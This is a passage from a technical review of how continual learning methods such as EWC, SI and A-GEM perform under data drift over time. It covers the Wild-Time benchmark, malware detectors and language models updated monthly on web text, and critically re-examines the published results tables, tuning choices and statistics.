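Unlike the EEG recordings, the data in the Wild-Time benchmark changed over calendar time. Yao and colleagues built the benchmark from five datasets and defined two tasks on one of them, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. They chose datasets that change gradually and on which models trained on past data do clearly worse on later data. They left out a set of weather records because accuracy on later months rose only from 46.1 to 47.6 per cent when those months were added to the training data. The results may therefore not apply to data on which drift does little to reduce accuracy.

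| Task | What the model predicts | Training years | Time slices | Training examples | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | A student's sex, from a portrait | 1930–1970 | 41 | 14,901 | 1971–2013 |
| FMoW-Time | Land use in a satellite image (62 categories) | 2002–2012 | 11 | 76,863 | 2013–2017 |
| Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days, from diagnosis and treatment codes | 2008–2013 | 2 | 116,565 | 2014–2019 |
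| Mortality | Death in hospital, from the same codes | 2008–2013 | 2 | 116,565 | 2014–2019 |
| HuffPost | News category of a headline (11 categories) | 2012–2015 | 4 | 35,558 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | Subject category of a paper title (172 categories) | 2007–2016 | 10 | 1,017,448 | 2017–2022 |

The paper gives conflicting dates for the satellite images, and the table uses the dates that match its counts of examples. The hospital data has only two training slices because the records give each admission date as a three-year range to protect patients' privacy.

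In the main test, training stops at a fixed date and the score is the average over all later time slices. Joint training uses all the training years at once, while fine-tuning, EWC, SI and A-GEM train on them in order. Yao and colleagues ran every method with three random seeds. To set the date, they tried splits that left between 40 and 80 per cent of the data for training and chose the one where joint training lost the most accuracy. This choice probably makes joint training look worse than it would at a typical date.

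A second test measures the model after it trains on each slice of the stream, using the data that comes next: ten years for Yearbook, six for the satellite images and the paper titles, three for the headlines, and one three-year block for the hospital tasks. This is closer to how people use a regularly updated model than the fixed test, in which a model last trained on portraits from 1970 has to classify portraits from 2013. Yao and colleagues show the streaming results only as graphs and report that they largely agree with those of the fixed test.

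### Accuracy after the split date

The table gives average performance on the test years, with standard deviations across the three seeds in brackets. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for mortality, which uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) because few patients die in hospital. AUC is the chance, also in percent, that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so guessing scores 50.

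| Task | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | A-GEM | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 82.0 (1.5) | 80.1 (0.2) | 78.7 (3.8) | 81.0 (1.4) | 79.5 (6.2) |
| FMoW-Time | 44.2 (0.6) | 44.0 (0.7) | 44.3 (1.0) | 44.1 (0.7) | 54.1 (0.3) |
| Readmission | 62.2 (3.7) | 66.4 (0.1) | 62.6 (3.3) | 64.0 (0.1) | 61.3 (3.5) |
| Mortality (AUC) | 63.4 (1.9) | 62.1 (1.5) | 61.8 (0.6) | 61.8 (0.3) | 72.9 (9.0) |
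| HuffPost | 69.6 (0.1) | 69.4 (1.0) | 70.5 (0.3) | 70.2 (0.5) | 70.4 (1.2) |
| arXiv | 50.3 (0.4) | 50.4 (0.1) | 50.2 (0.4) | 50.3 (0.4) | 45.9 (1.0) |

The satellite figures need some caution. The paper's main table repeats SI's scores in the fine-tuning row, so the fine-tuning figure above comes from the paper's appendix. The leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, has different scores: 45.8 for fine-tuning, 45.6 for EWC, 44.9 for SI, 45.2 for A-GEM and 52.0 for joint training. Joint training leads fine-tuning by 10 points in the paper and 6 on the leaderboard. In both, EWC, SI and A-GEM are within a point of fine-tuning.

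Of the 18 comparisons between a protective method and fine-tuning, 11 favour fine-tuning and seven favour the protective method. The strongest statistical evidence for a protective method is SI's gain on HuffPost, which is less than one point. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.02, but 18 such tests would be expected to produce about one result below 0.05 by chance alone.

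### When recent data matters more and when old data does

Fine-tuning beat joint training by 4.4 points on arXiv, but joint training won by 9.9 points on the satellite images. Fine-tuning still led on arXiv with two alternative language models, by 3.5 and 4.5 points, and joint training still led on the satellite images with two alternative image networks, by about 7 points.

The drifting-quantity example suggests why. Recent data should be enough when each slice is large and the change is fast. Otherwise, old data should help. The arXiv data has over 120,000 training titles from 2016 alone, and joint training loses 8 points between the training and test years. The satellite data has 62 categories and far fewer images, and joint training loses only 4 points.

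If the example is right, shrinking every slice should also make old data more valuable. Yao and colleagues repeated the fixed test with 30 per cent of each slice for training instead of 90. Fine-tuning's lead on arXiv fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, and joint training's lead rose from 9.9 to 11.3 points on the satellite images and from 9.5 to 11.9 on mortality. All three changes are in the predicted direction, though the mortality results vary too much between seeds to be strong evidence. Accuracy on two other tasks was too low to test the prediction. Even on held-out data from the training years, fine-tuning, EWC and A-GEM did no better than guessing on Yearbook portraits, and no method got more than 17 per cent of HuffPost headlines right.

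Joint training's weakness on arXiv may be partly due to too little training. It ran for 6,000 steps with 64 titles each, so it used at most 38 per cent of the training titles, and only about one in eight of those came from 2016. A model trained on the years in order spends its final steps entirely on 2016. Joint training might have caught up if it had run longer or sampled recent titles more often.

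On mortality, joint training's score varied by 9 points between seeds, so its lead of 9.5 points is weak evidence by itself. But six other methods that use all the training years together, such as weight averaging and training on blends of examples, scored between 69.5 and 78.0, while the four methods that trained in sequence scored between 61.8 and 63.4. In the worse of the two test periods, fine-tuning's AUC was 52, hardly better than guessing, compared with 66 for joint training.

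Fine-tuning forgot little about the earlier patients. On held-out records from the training years, its AUC was 90.0, compared with 90.9 for joint training, so a method against forgetting could have saved almost nothing. Training on both periods at once may instead have helped by discouraging the network from relying on patterns specific to one of them. If so, old data was useful on this task for a reason that EWC, SI and A-GEM were not designed to exploit.

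### The exception on hospital readmission

EWC's largest gain was on readmission, where it scored 66.4 per cent and fine-tuning scored 62.2. EWC's scores were almost identical across runs, but fine-tuning's had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. With three seeds each, the gain could easily be due to chance. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.19, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from −5 to +13 points.

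Fine-tuning was even less stable on held-out records from the training years, where its standard deviation was 10.8 points. With three runs, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst were at least 18 points apart. At least one run evidently went badly, which would lower fine-tuning's average on future patients too. EWC may have made training more stable, which would be a different benefit from preserving knowledge of earlier patients.

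The task is also a poor test of drift. When Yao and colleagues added data from the later years to joint training, its accuracy on those years fell from 61.3 to 57.2 per cent, whereas it rose on each of the other five tasks. Since training on the right period did not help, the obstacle is probably not outdated knowledge, and EWC's result here is weak evidence about protecting old knowledge under drift.

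### How much the methods protected

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results of continual learning methods. Most of these methods aim to prevent forgetting, while Wild-Time measures performance on future data. Those that also aim to help with future tasks, such as A-GEM, have shown gains only on artificial sequences like Split CIFAR and Split CUB, not on natural drift.

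The second explanation describes the methods' track record more than it explains it. Even on those sequences, A-GEM learned new tasks only slightly faster than fine-tuning. The first explanation can be tested, because it implies that the methods should at least have beaten fine-tuning on past data. The appendix reports accuracy on held-out examples from all the training years, which for a model trained year by year mostly measures performance on past data.

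| Task | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | A-GEM | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 95.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| FMoW-Time | 47.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 58.1 |
| Readmission | 69.7 | 77.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| Mortality (AUC) | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| HuffPost | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| arXiv | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 53.8 |

On the satellite images, headlines and paper titles, the three methods are within 0.6 points of fine-tuning on the training years, and on mortality they are slightly worse. They seem to have prevented almost no forgetting on these tasks, so their ties with fine-tuning on future data are weak evidence about how preventing forgetting would affect those results. This is clearest on the satellite images, where better results on the past were possible, since joint training was 10 points better on both old and new images.

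Only the Yearbook task shows the expected trade-off. All three methods scored 1 to 2 points higher than fine-tuning on portraits from the training years and 1 to 3 points lower on later ones. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so they support the argument only weakly.

The settings help explain why the methods did so little. Yao and colleagues used an EWC strength of 0.5 on five tasks and 1.0 on mortality, an SI strength of 0.1 on all six, and an A-GEM memory of 1,000 examples. They state that they tuned every method by grid search on held-out data from the training years, but they also call these values defaults, and they list 0.1 as the default for SI and 1,000 as the default memory in the instructions for their published code. A separate search for each task would be unlikely to choose the same SI strength six times unless the grid was very coarse or the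 choice hardly affected the results.

The EWC strengths are hard to interpret because neither the paper nor the code's instructions state whether the Fisher values are summed or averaged over examples. Van de Ven finds this omission common in work on EWC. Summing rather than averaging can change the appropriate strength by several orders of magnitude, as the arithmetic of λ showed. If the code averages both the loss and the Fisher values, and adds up the Fisher values over time, a strength of 0.5 is about half the Bayesian value. Even then, the penalty could be very weak, since Liu and Chang found that Fisher values can almost vanish in a confident network.

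In the test with 30 per cent of the data, SI and fine-tuning have identical scores on both hospital tasks, to the second decimal of every mean and standard deviation. The SI penalty may have had no measurable effect in these runs, or someone may have copied the wrong row, as seems to have happened with the satellite images in the main table.

A-GEM's memory of 1,000 examples was small for the larger tasks. On arXiv, it held 0.1 per cent of the training set, or fewer than six titles per category, spread over ten years. On Yearbook, which has only two categories, it held 7 per cent of the training set. Apart from the unstable readmission task, A-GEM improved most clearly on fine-tuning's accuracy on past data in Yearbook.

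The fixed test therefore shows only that EWC, SI and A-GEM gave no reliable advantage on future data with these settings. It does not show whether stronger protection would have helped on the satellite images, where old data was clearly useful, or reduced accuracy on arXiv, where it was not.

### The 2026 re-run

Iovine and colleagues reran the official Wild-Time code on Yearbook and the satellite images, using the streaming test. Their "current year" figures are for the year each model last trained on, so they measure how well a method learns new data. The last column gives results for their version of ERM.

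| Dataset | Measure (%) | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | A-GEM | Separate model per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Current year | 95.4 | 95.2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| | Following years | 92.4 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 |
| FMoW-Time | Current year | 32.5 | – | 30.8 | 16.2 | 31.9 |
| | Following years | 27.1 | – | 26.8 | 6.9 | 25.7 |

EWC and fine-tuning score almost the same on Yearbook, and their lowest scores on later years are both 70.3 per cent, which again suggests that the penalty had little effect. SI and A-GEM do worse than fine-tuning on both the current year and later years, as one would expect if protecting earlier learning makes new data harder to learn. However, Iovine and colleagues give no standard deviations, so it is unclear whether a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

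Fine-tuning beats the separate models by 0.6 points on later portraits and 1.4 points on later satellite images. These gaps measure what fine-tuning gains from earlier years without any protection. They are small, but none of the three protective methods adds more than 0.2 points to them.

Drift probably has little to do with A-GEM's 6.9 per cent on later satellite images. A-GEM reached only half of fine-tuning's accuracy on the year it had just trained on, so it had failed to learn the task in the first place. It matched fine-tuning in the original fixed test, so a fault in the code or an unsuitable setting seems a likelier cause than a general weakness of the method.

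Every method is much less accurate on the satellite images in the streaming test than in the fixed test. The streaming average covers models last trained in 2002 to 2011, and most of those years have only a few thousand images. The large sets of images from 2010 to 2012, which make up three quarters of the training images in the fixed test, contribute much less to the streaming results.

### Separating drift from difficulty

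To separate the effects of drift from those of harder data, Iovine and colleagues propose the Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS). For a model trained up to time t, it compares accuracy on the next n slices with the accuracy of models trained up to each of those slices:

TAS = average of A(t, t+k) / average of A(t+k, t+k), for k = 1 to n

A(t, u) is the accuracy on slice u of a model trained up to slice t. Suppose a model scores 60 and 50 per cent on the next two slices, and models trained up to those slices score 80 and 70 per cent on them. The TAS is the ratio of the two averages, 55/75, or 73 per cent. If the later slices were harder for all models, both averages would fall and the score would change little. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 for cases where the older model does better.

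The score is useful for following one method over time, but it is misleading for choosing between methods because it compares each method with itself. A method that learns every slice badly can still score well. On Yearbook, A-GEM and fine-tuning both have a TAS of 96.2 per cent, although A-GEM is 5 points less accurate on later portraits. Fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than SI on both current and later satellite images, but its TAS is 75.9 per cent and SI's is 80.1, which Iovine and colleagues take as a sign of SI's robustness.

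Another measure is how many years a model keeps at least 60 per cent of the accuracy of models trained up to those later years. On the satellite images, this averages 5.1 years for fine-tuning, 4.8 for SI and 1.7 for A-GEM, so SI's models did not stay accurate for longer than fine-tuned ones, even though they retained what they had learned from earlier data.

The case that the task itself gets harder over time rests mainly on Yearbook. Iovine and colleagues plotted a network's internal representation of the portraits in two dimensions. Portraits of male and female students formed mostly separate clusters in 1955–1964, and the clusters overlapped increasingly in later decades. If the sexes came to look more alike in portraits, even an up-to-date model would make more mistakes.

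Results from the original benchmark suggest that difficulty explains only a small part of the loss. Yao and colleagues report that joint training was 98.0 per cent accurate on held-out portraits from the training years and 79.5 per cent accurate on later ones. When the later years were included in training, accuracy on the later portraits was 94.6 per cent. By this estimate, drift accounts for about 15 points of the 18.5-point loss and difficulty for about 3.4. Difficulty may account for more, because the test set contains every portrait from the later years and so probably overlapped with the enlarged training set, which would inflate the 94.6 per cent figure.

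Difficulty matters for estimating how fast the world is changing. It cannot explain why EWC ties with fine-tuning, since both face the same portraits.

### Small tabular datasets

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, tested the Wild-Time methods on much smaller problems. They used 18 tabular datasets, eight of them artificial. One artificial dataset has two interlocking crescents of points that rotate from one slice to the next, so the correct label for a given point changes. The real datasets include electricity prices, American census records and one player's chess games. In a heart-disease dataset, the slices are age groups rather than time periods. Most of the datasets have between 300 and 2,000 examples, and the chess data has 27 slices of about 20 games.

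Their tuning suited the question better than Wild-Time's. They chose settings by AUC on slices later than the training data, and searched EWC strengths from about 1.6 to 7.4 and SI strengths from 0.05 to 0.2. These ranges are still narrow, and they exclude zero, which would make both methods identical to fine-tuning.

EWC and SI made no visible difference to AUC on future data, which was 0.594 for fine-tuning, 0.603 for EWC and 0.597 for SI. The 95 per cent intervals for fine-tuning and SI were 0.02 to 0.03 either side. A-GEM had the highest AUC of the four methods on held-out data from the training period, at 0.741 compared with 0.693 for fine-tuning. On future data, A-GEM's accuracy was 51 per cent with the date as an input and 49 per cent without it, compared with 63 and 58 per cent for joint training.

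Joint training's lead does not prove that old data was valuable. Helli and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the last slice alone, and its future AUC was 0.666, well above that of fine-tuning, which had seen the same slice and all the earlier ones. Learning such tiny slices in sequence must have left the fine-tuned network in a poor state, and a method that holds the network close to that state can hardly help.

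Without the date as an input, joint training reached 58 per cent accuracy on future data, no better than the 59 per cent of the network trained on the last slice. The old examples became useful when the network was given their dates. Helli and colleagues went further by pretraining a model on about 30 million artificial datasets whose underlying causal relationships change over time. Given a new dataset with its dates, the model can infer the direction of change and extrapolate it into the future. Its accuracy on future slices was 74 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the same kind of model pretrained without drift. EWC, SI and A-GEM can't use this information because none of them records the dates of old examples.

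## Results in malware detection, where old data stays relevant

Malware changes from month to month, so a detector trained on last year's files misses more and more new malware. But attackers can also reuse old programs against a detector that has forgotten them, so EWC, SI and A-GEM are more likely to help here than on most of the Wild-Time tasks.

### Why a detector should remember old malware

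If an antivirus company trains a malware detector and then updates it only on new files, the detector recognises less of the older malware with each update. Eventually an attacker can reuse an old program, or a slightly modified copy, without being caught. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) calls this a retrograde malware attack. Forgetting also increases false alarms, because the detector starts to flag harmless programs that it used to accept.

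Antivirus products can still catch exact copies with signatures, stored patterns that match known files. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) points out that signatures fail once an attacker changes the file a little, so the learned detector has to cover the variants. Malware comes in families that share much of their code, and a fairly small number of families dominate on Android phones for several years at a time. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a family's features persist and reappear, even though a single malicious file may soon be obsolete.

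*MADAR* includes monthly counts for EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs mostly from 2018. The data drifts from month to month, but many malware families recur. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared in February, along with 425 that were absent in January. Emotet was among the ten most common families in 11 of the 12 months.

Detectors still need regular updates. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) found that four kinds of classifier were much more accurate when retrained than when trained only once. Which older data an update should keep is a separate question.

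### Monthly updates on Windows programs

In *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022) tested eleven continual learning methods, ten of them with monthly updates. They divided the EMBER files from 2018 into twelve slices and trained a network to tell malware from harmless programs. Its inputs were 2,381 features of each file, such as header fields and the functions the program imports. They ran each method ten times with different initial weights.

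| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest of the twelve scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| EWC | 92.8 | 90.0 |
| Online EWC | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| SI | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| A-GEM | 77.5 | 67.4 |
| Experience replay | 75.9 | 65 |
| Joint training | 95.9 | 93.2 |

The other five methods, four of which train on artificial old examples from a generative model, scored between 93.1 and 93.4 per cent.

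The score after each update is the average accuracy on held-out files from every month so far, and the table gives the mean of the twelve scores. None of these figures measures forward performance. *MADAR* gives this formula and uses it to be consistent with the earlier work. Accuracy on the month just learned makes up about 26 per cent of the mean, and accuracy on earlier months makes up the rest. January's files count for 26 per cent because they appear in all twelve scores, while December's count for less than 1 per cent.

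Unlike in Wild-Time's main test, models score higher on this test if they remember old data, so a method that prevents forgetting should do well. Joint training made about 40 per cent fewer errors than fine-tuning, so improvement was possible, but EWC and SI did no better than fine-tuning.

### What a small sample of old files adds

In a second experiment, Rahman, Wright and Coull mixed a random share of all the stored files into each month's training. Fine-tuning scored 93.0 per cent and joint training 96.4. The score rose with the share of old files replayed, from 93.9 per cent at a 1 per cent share to 94.5 at 5 per cent, 94.7 at 10 per cent, 95.0 at 20 per cent and 95.4 at 50 per cent. Training with 20 per cent replayed took about half as long as joint training.

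The gain from the 1 per cent sample has been attributed to the size of the archive, which grows to several times the size of a new slice, so that even a small share of it is a significant part of the training data. The monthly counts in *MADAR* don't really support this. One per cent of the archive never exceeds about 8 per cent of the number of new files, and in December it is about 6,500 files against 100,000 new ones. The sample still produced about a quarter of the improvement that joint training did. The old data evidently contained useful information that a few thousand examples could preserve but the penalties of EWC and SI did not.

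*MADAR* tests whether choosing old files carefully helps further. It divides the malware part of the memory among families in proportion to their size. Half of each family's share goes to typical files and half to outliers, which are files that an algorithm can easily separate from the rest. The table compares this method with random selection on the EMBER data and on Android apps from 2008 to 2016, with yearly updates. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent, measured as before.

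| Old files in memory | Windows, random | Windows, *MADAR* | Android, random | Android, *MADAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| 10,000 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| 100,000 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 97.0 |

Fine-tuning scored 93.1 per cent on the Windows files and 94.4 on the Android apps. Joint training scored 96.4 and 97.3, with about half as many errors as fine-tuning on the Android apps. Replaying old files gives most of the benefit, and choosing them carefully adds at most 0.6 points in these comparisons. Old data therefore stayed useful over nine years of change, at least for a score that includes the old years.

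### Why A-GEM and experience replay did so badly

Rahman, Wright and Coull don't explain, in the text or the appendix, why the two methods that store real examples scored more than 15 points below fine-tuning. Ordinary forgetting can't be the reason, because fine-tuning has no protection against it and still scored 93 per cent.

The later results for A-GEM and experience replay in *MADAR* suggest a fault in the code or the settings. When the memory grew from 1,000 to 100,000 Windows files, A-GEM's score fell from 80.5 to 70.0 per cent and experience replay's from 80.6 to 69.9. Random replay, which like experience replay mixes stored files into the training data, improved with the same amounts of memory. A-GEM and experience replay use their memories in quite different ways, yet their scores were within 0.1 points of each other at every memory size. On the Android apps, both scored between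 40 and 57 per cent, whereas a detector that labelled every app harmless would have scored about 90, because about nine in ten of those apps are harmless.

A-GEM and experience replay both beat fine-tuning on EMBER when the task was different. Rahman, Wright and Coull divided 100 malware families into twenty groups of five, and the network had to name a file's family after being told its group. A-GEM averaged 90.4 per cent, experience replay 94.0 and fine-tuning 75.7. A-GEM's failure on monthly updates is therefore very weak evidence about how it copes with drift.

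### Explanations for the penalties' failure

Rahman, Wright and Coull suggest two reasons why methods that work on images fail on malware. First, the malware classes overlap. In two-dimensional plots of the features, handwritten digits form fairly clear clusters, while the EMBER classes lie on top of one another. Second, a file must have a valid structure to run, which limits the combinations of features that can occur. They suspect that the penalties cannot capture such complicated data.

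They did not test either explanation separately. Overlapping classes and constrained features may make EWC less effective, but their own results show that these don't prevent it from working. On the test with groups of families, which uses the same features, EWC scored 85.9 per cent, ten points above fine-tuning, while SI scored 73.6 per cent, two points below fine-tuning.

A simpler possible explanation is that the penalties in EWC and SI were weak, since both methods tied with fine-tuning even on past data. The descriptions of these methods don't give the penalty strengths. However, EWC's lowest score was 1.3 points below fine-tuning's, so its penalty may have had an unhelpful effect.

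The drift within one year was also mild. Fine-tuning's accuracy never fell below 91.3 per cent, so it had not forgotten much. Joint training became more accurate as the year went on, which Rahman, Wright and Coull attribute to the growing amount of training data, so part of its lead may come from having more examples rather than from avoiding forgetting. In the example with one drifting quantity, averaging over the past also did best when change was slow. The EMBER results don't show how useful old data would be if malware changed faster.

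### Past and future malware on Android

Ghiani and colleagues updated a small network on successive three-month slices of two Android app datasets, ELSA (2017–2019) and TESSERACT (2014–2018). After each update, they tested it on all slices so far, and then on the latest slice and all later ones. These tests are labelled "past" and "future" in the table, although both include the latest slice. The figures are F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the updates and five runs.

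| Method | ELSA, past | ELSA, future | TESSERACT, past | TESSERACT, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.5 | 82.7 | 88.8 | 75.1 |
| EWC | 84.5 | 82.7 | 88.8 | 74.9 |
| SI | 84.4 | 82.7 | 88.9 | 74.9 |
| A-GEM | 84.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 75.0 |
| Replay | 84.6 | 82.1 | 89.2 | 73.7 |
| EWC with replay | 84.5 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 76.7 |
| Joint training | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.9 | 75.8 |

Joint training beat fine-tuning by 3.3 and 5.1 points on past apps, but by less than 0.1 and 0.7 points on future ones. In these datasets, old apps mainly helped the detector recognise old malware. This may also explain joint training's lead on EMBER, where the score mostly covers past months. Whether old data is worth keeping then depends on how often attackers reuse old programs, which none of these experiments measures.

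EWC and SI tied with fine-tuning in both directions, probably because their penalties had very little effect. Ghiani and colleagues set the strength of both penalties to 0.001 and used the Avalanche library. In van de Ven's tests, EWC needed a far larger penalty strength (λ) when the Fisher information was computed Avalanche's way. A-GEM, with a memory of 200 apps, also tied with fine-tuning, without the collapse seen on EMBER.

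EWC with replay scored 1.6 F1 points higher than fine-tuning on future TESSERACT apps, and also beat joint training. The gain is hard to attribute to EWC's penalty, because EWC alone made no difference and replay alone lowered the score. These scores have reported standard deviations of 6 to 10 points, and there was no gain on ELSA.

### Files that an update newly misses

An average can hide changes that matter to users. If an updated detector catches five new malicious files but misses five that the previous version caught, accuracy stays the same even though users lose protection against five threats. Ghiani and colleagues call this security regression and measure it as the percentage of malware that the previous version caught and the updated version misses.

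After each update, the fine-tuned detector newly missed an average of 3.2 per cent of the malware among past ELSA apps. The figure was 3.4 with EWC or SI and 3.5 with A-GEM, but 2.6 with EWC and replay combined and 1.2 with joint training. On TESSERACT, it was 2.9 with fine-tuning, 2.4 with EWC and replay combined, 2.3 with replay alone and 0.5 with joint training. Since replay alone did slightly better than the combination, the stored examples probably account for the improvement over fine-tuning.

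To reduce these misses further, Ghiani and colleagues used positive congruent training, which penalises differences between the new detector's outputs and the previous detector's. The penalty covers every training file and is stronger for files that the previous detector classified correctly. Unlike EWC, which constrains weights, this technique constrains predictions directly. It cut newly missed malware on past apps to about 1 per cent on ELSA and 1.8 per cent on TESSERACT.

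With the penalty, the detector caught 62 per cent of malware among future TESSERACT apps, compared with 71 per cent for fine-tuning, and F1 fell from 75.1 to 70.7. It also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that it had become less likely to label any app as malware. On ELSA, the penalty did not change F1 on future apps. The TESSERACT result is a better example of protection harming future performance than most in Wild-Time, because here the protection was shown to work.

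Combining the penalty with EWC and replay recovered most of the loss on TESSERACT. F1 on future apps was 74.2. Malware that the model caught before an update but missed afterwards made up 0.6 per cent of the malware in the same test, compared with 2.1 per cent for fine-tuning. Ghiani and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the setting. Stable predictions matter most where a returning threat would do serious harm, and future performance may matter more where malware quickly becomes obsolete.

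### Better results for EWC and A-GEM

Amalapuram and colleagues developed SEED for companies that can't label every file, since an analyst can review only about 80 a day. SEED uses labels for 20 per cent of the files in an initial period. An analyst then labels a fixed number each month, 100 in the main comparison. SEED stores the labelled files for replay and removes the part of each update that lies along gradient directions from earlier malware.

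The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for malware, averaged over all months, where 1 is perfect. BODMAS contains about a year of Windows programs, AndroZoo three years of Android apps and APIGraph seven. CBRS and MIR are forms of replay that select stored examples differently. EWC and A-GEM were trained with every file labelled, in the initial period and afterwards, so the results don't show how well they work when labels are scarce. Their training data also included the later months that the comparison calls "unseen".

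| Method | Labels | BODMAS | AndroZoo | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | all | 0.616 | 0.910 | 0.944 |
| A-GEM | all | 0.612 | 0.926 | 0.954 |
| CBRS | all | 0.648 | 0.831 | 0.928 |
| MIR | all | 0.635 | 0.887 | 0.941 |
| SEED | some | 0.755 | 0.863 | 0.940 |

On both Android datasets, A-GEM and EWC beat the two replay methods, which is further evidence that A-GEM's scores on EMBER were not simply due to the data being malware. On BODMAS, A-GEM and EWC did slightly worse than replay and much worse than SEED, even though SEED had far fewer labels.

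This comparison doesn't include fine-tuning or joint training as a baseline, so A-GEM's memory may contribute little to its good scores. *McNdroid* (2026), a newer benchmark of Android malware over several years, includes experience replay and both baselines, but not EWC, SI or A-GEM.

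## Results for models trained on years of web data

Malware detectors learn from thousands of files a month, while a language model updated on web pages learns from billions of words. Li and colleagues built the TiC-LM benchmark to study these updates across eleven years of web pages. They tested EWC, but not SI or A-GEM, and measured performance on past, current and future text of several kinds, some of which change much faster than others.

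### How the benchmark works

The training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li and colleagues used 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They removed duplicate pages within each month but not between months, so a page that stays online can appear many times.

They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Every model trained first on 110 billion tokens from May 2013 and then on each of the 113 later months in turn. Each later month supplied just under 1 billion tokens in the runs with 220 billion tokens in total, and about 2.9 billion in the runs with 440 billion, which used only the larger model.

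The benchmark measures regret, which is a model's log-perplexity minus that of a reference model of the same size trained on all the months. Lower regret is better, and a regret of 0.10 means perplexity is about 10.5 per cent higher than the reference model's. The reference model was trained on 220 billion tokens, so a model trained on 440 billion can have negative regret.

Backward, current and forward regret are averages over the corresponding months. The forward average includes months up to ten years ahead, although nobody would rely on a model that is updated monthly for nearly that long. It therefore measures how models age more than how well they would do next month.

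### EWC on general web text

The table compares EWC with fine-tuning for the 3-billion-weight model, on held-out pages from the same crawls.

| Total tokens | Method | Backward | Current | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 billion | Fine-tuning | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| | EWC | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.162 |
| 440 billion | Fine-tuning | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| | EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |

In the longer runs, EWC lowered perplexity on old text by 2.7 per cent, as its designers intended, but raised it by 2.2 per cent on the newest text and by 0.7 per cent on future text. These differences are small but not due to chance, since current and forward regret varied by less than 0.001 across three fine-tuning runs. The trade-off between old and newer text was barely visible in Wild-Time.

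The EWC penalty had an effect here because Li and colleagues searched a very wide range of penalty strengths (λ). On the first ten months, λ values of 1, 10 and 10,000 gave the same three regrets to four decimal places. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that EWC ties with fine-tuning. They found that only very large values could make up for the tiny Fisher values, and chose 10 million. At 100 million, all three regrets were much worse.

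Over those ten months, backward regret was 0.0013 with λ at 10 million, compared with 0.0025 at the weakest settings. Current regret was the same, and forward regret was slightly lower. The high λ led to worse results on new text only over the full eleven years. In the example with one drifting quantity, averaging over the past also helped at first and hurt later.

EWC's importance values seem to have contributed little in the shorter runs. Fine-tuning with half the usual peak learning rate gave regrets of 0.062, 0.034 and 0.163, within 0.002 of EWC's on every measure. Most of EWC's effect on general web text could therefore come from slowing all learning rather than protecting the right weights. EWC also took about 30 per cent more computing time in this implementation.

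EWC raised forward regret more when there was more new text, by 0.007 in the longer runs compared with 0.001 in the shorter ones. This fits the prediction that old data is less useful when each slice is larger. But Li and colleagues tuned λ on the shorter runs. With three times as many training steps per month, the weights can move further from their old values, so the same λ may have restrained them more.

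### Fast and slow domains

Other tests evaluate the same models on particular kinds of text. Two measure perplexity on accepted answers from question-and-answer sites, one for programming (Stack Overflow) and one for mathematics. Two others use the official documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, and NumPy, a numerical computing library that dates back to 1995. The Wikipedia tests measure perplexity on proper nouns, separately for passages that changed between successive versions of the encyclopedia and passages that didn't.

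In the table, each cell gives the regret of fine-tuning and then of EWC, for the 3-billion-weight model trained on 440 billion tokens.

| Test | Backward | Current | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.017 / 0.039 | 0.045 / 0.073 | 0.142 / 0.155 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 / 0.055 | −0.002 / 0.069 | 0.175 / 0.211 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 / 0.063 | 0.070 / 0.066 | 0.065 / 0.059 |
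| Mathematics questions | 0.048 / 0.014 | 0.030 / 0.004 | 0.013 / 0.000 |
| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.018 / 0.015 | 0.026 / 0.030 | 0.072 / 0.074 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged passages | 0.026 / 0.016 | 0.031 / 0.029 | 0.056 / 0.058 |

EWC was worse than fine-tuning on all three measures for Stack Overflow and PyTorch, and better on all three for mathematics. It did worse even on old Stack Overflow answers and old PyTorch documentation, which it might have been expected to protect. This can happen when a model learns little about a subject in the first place.

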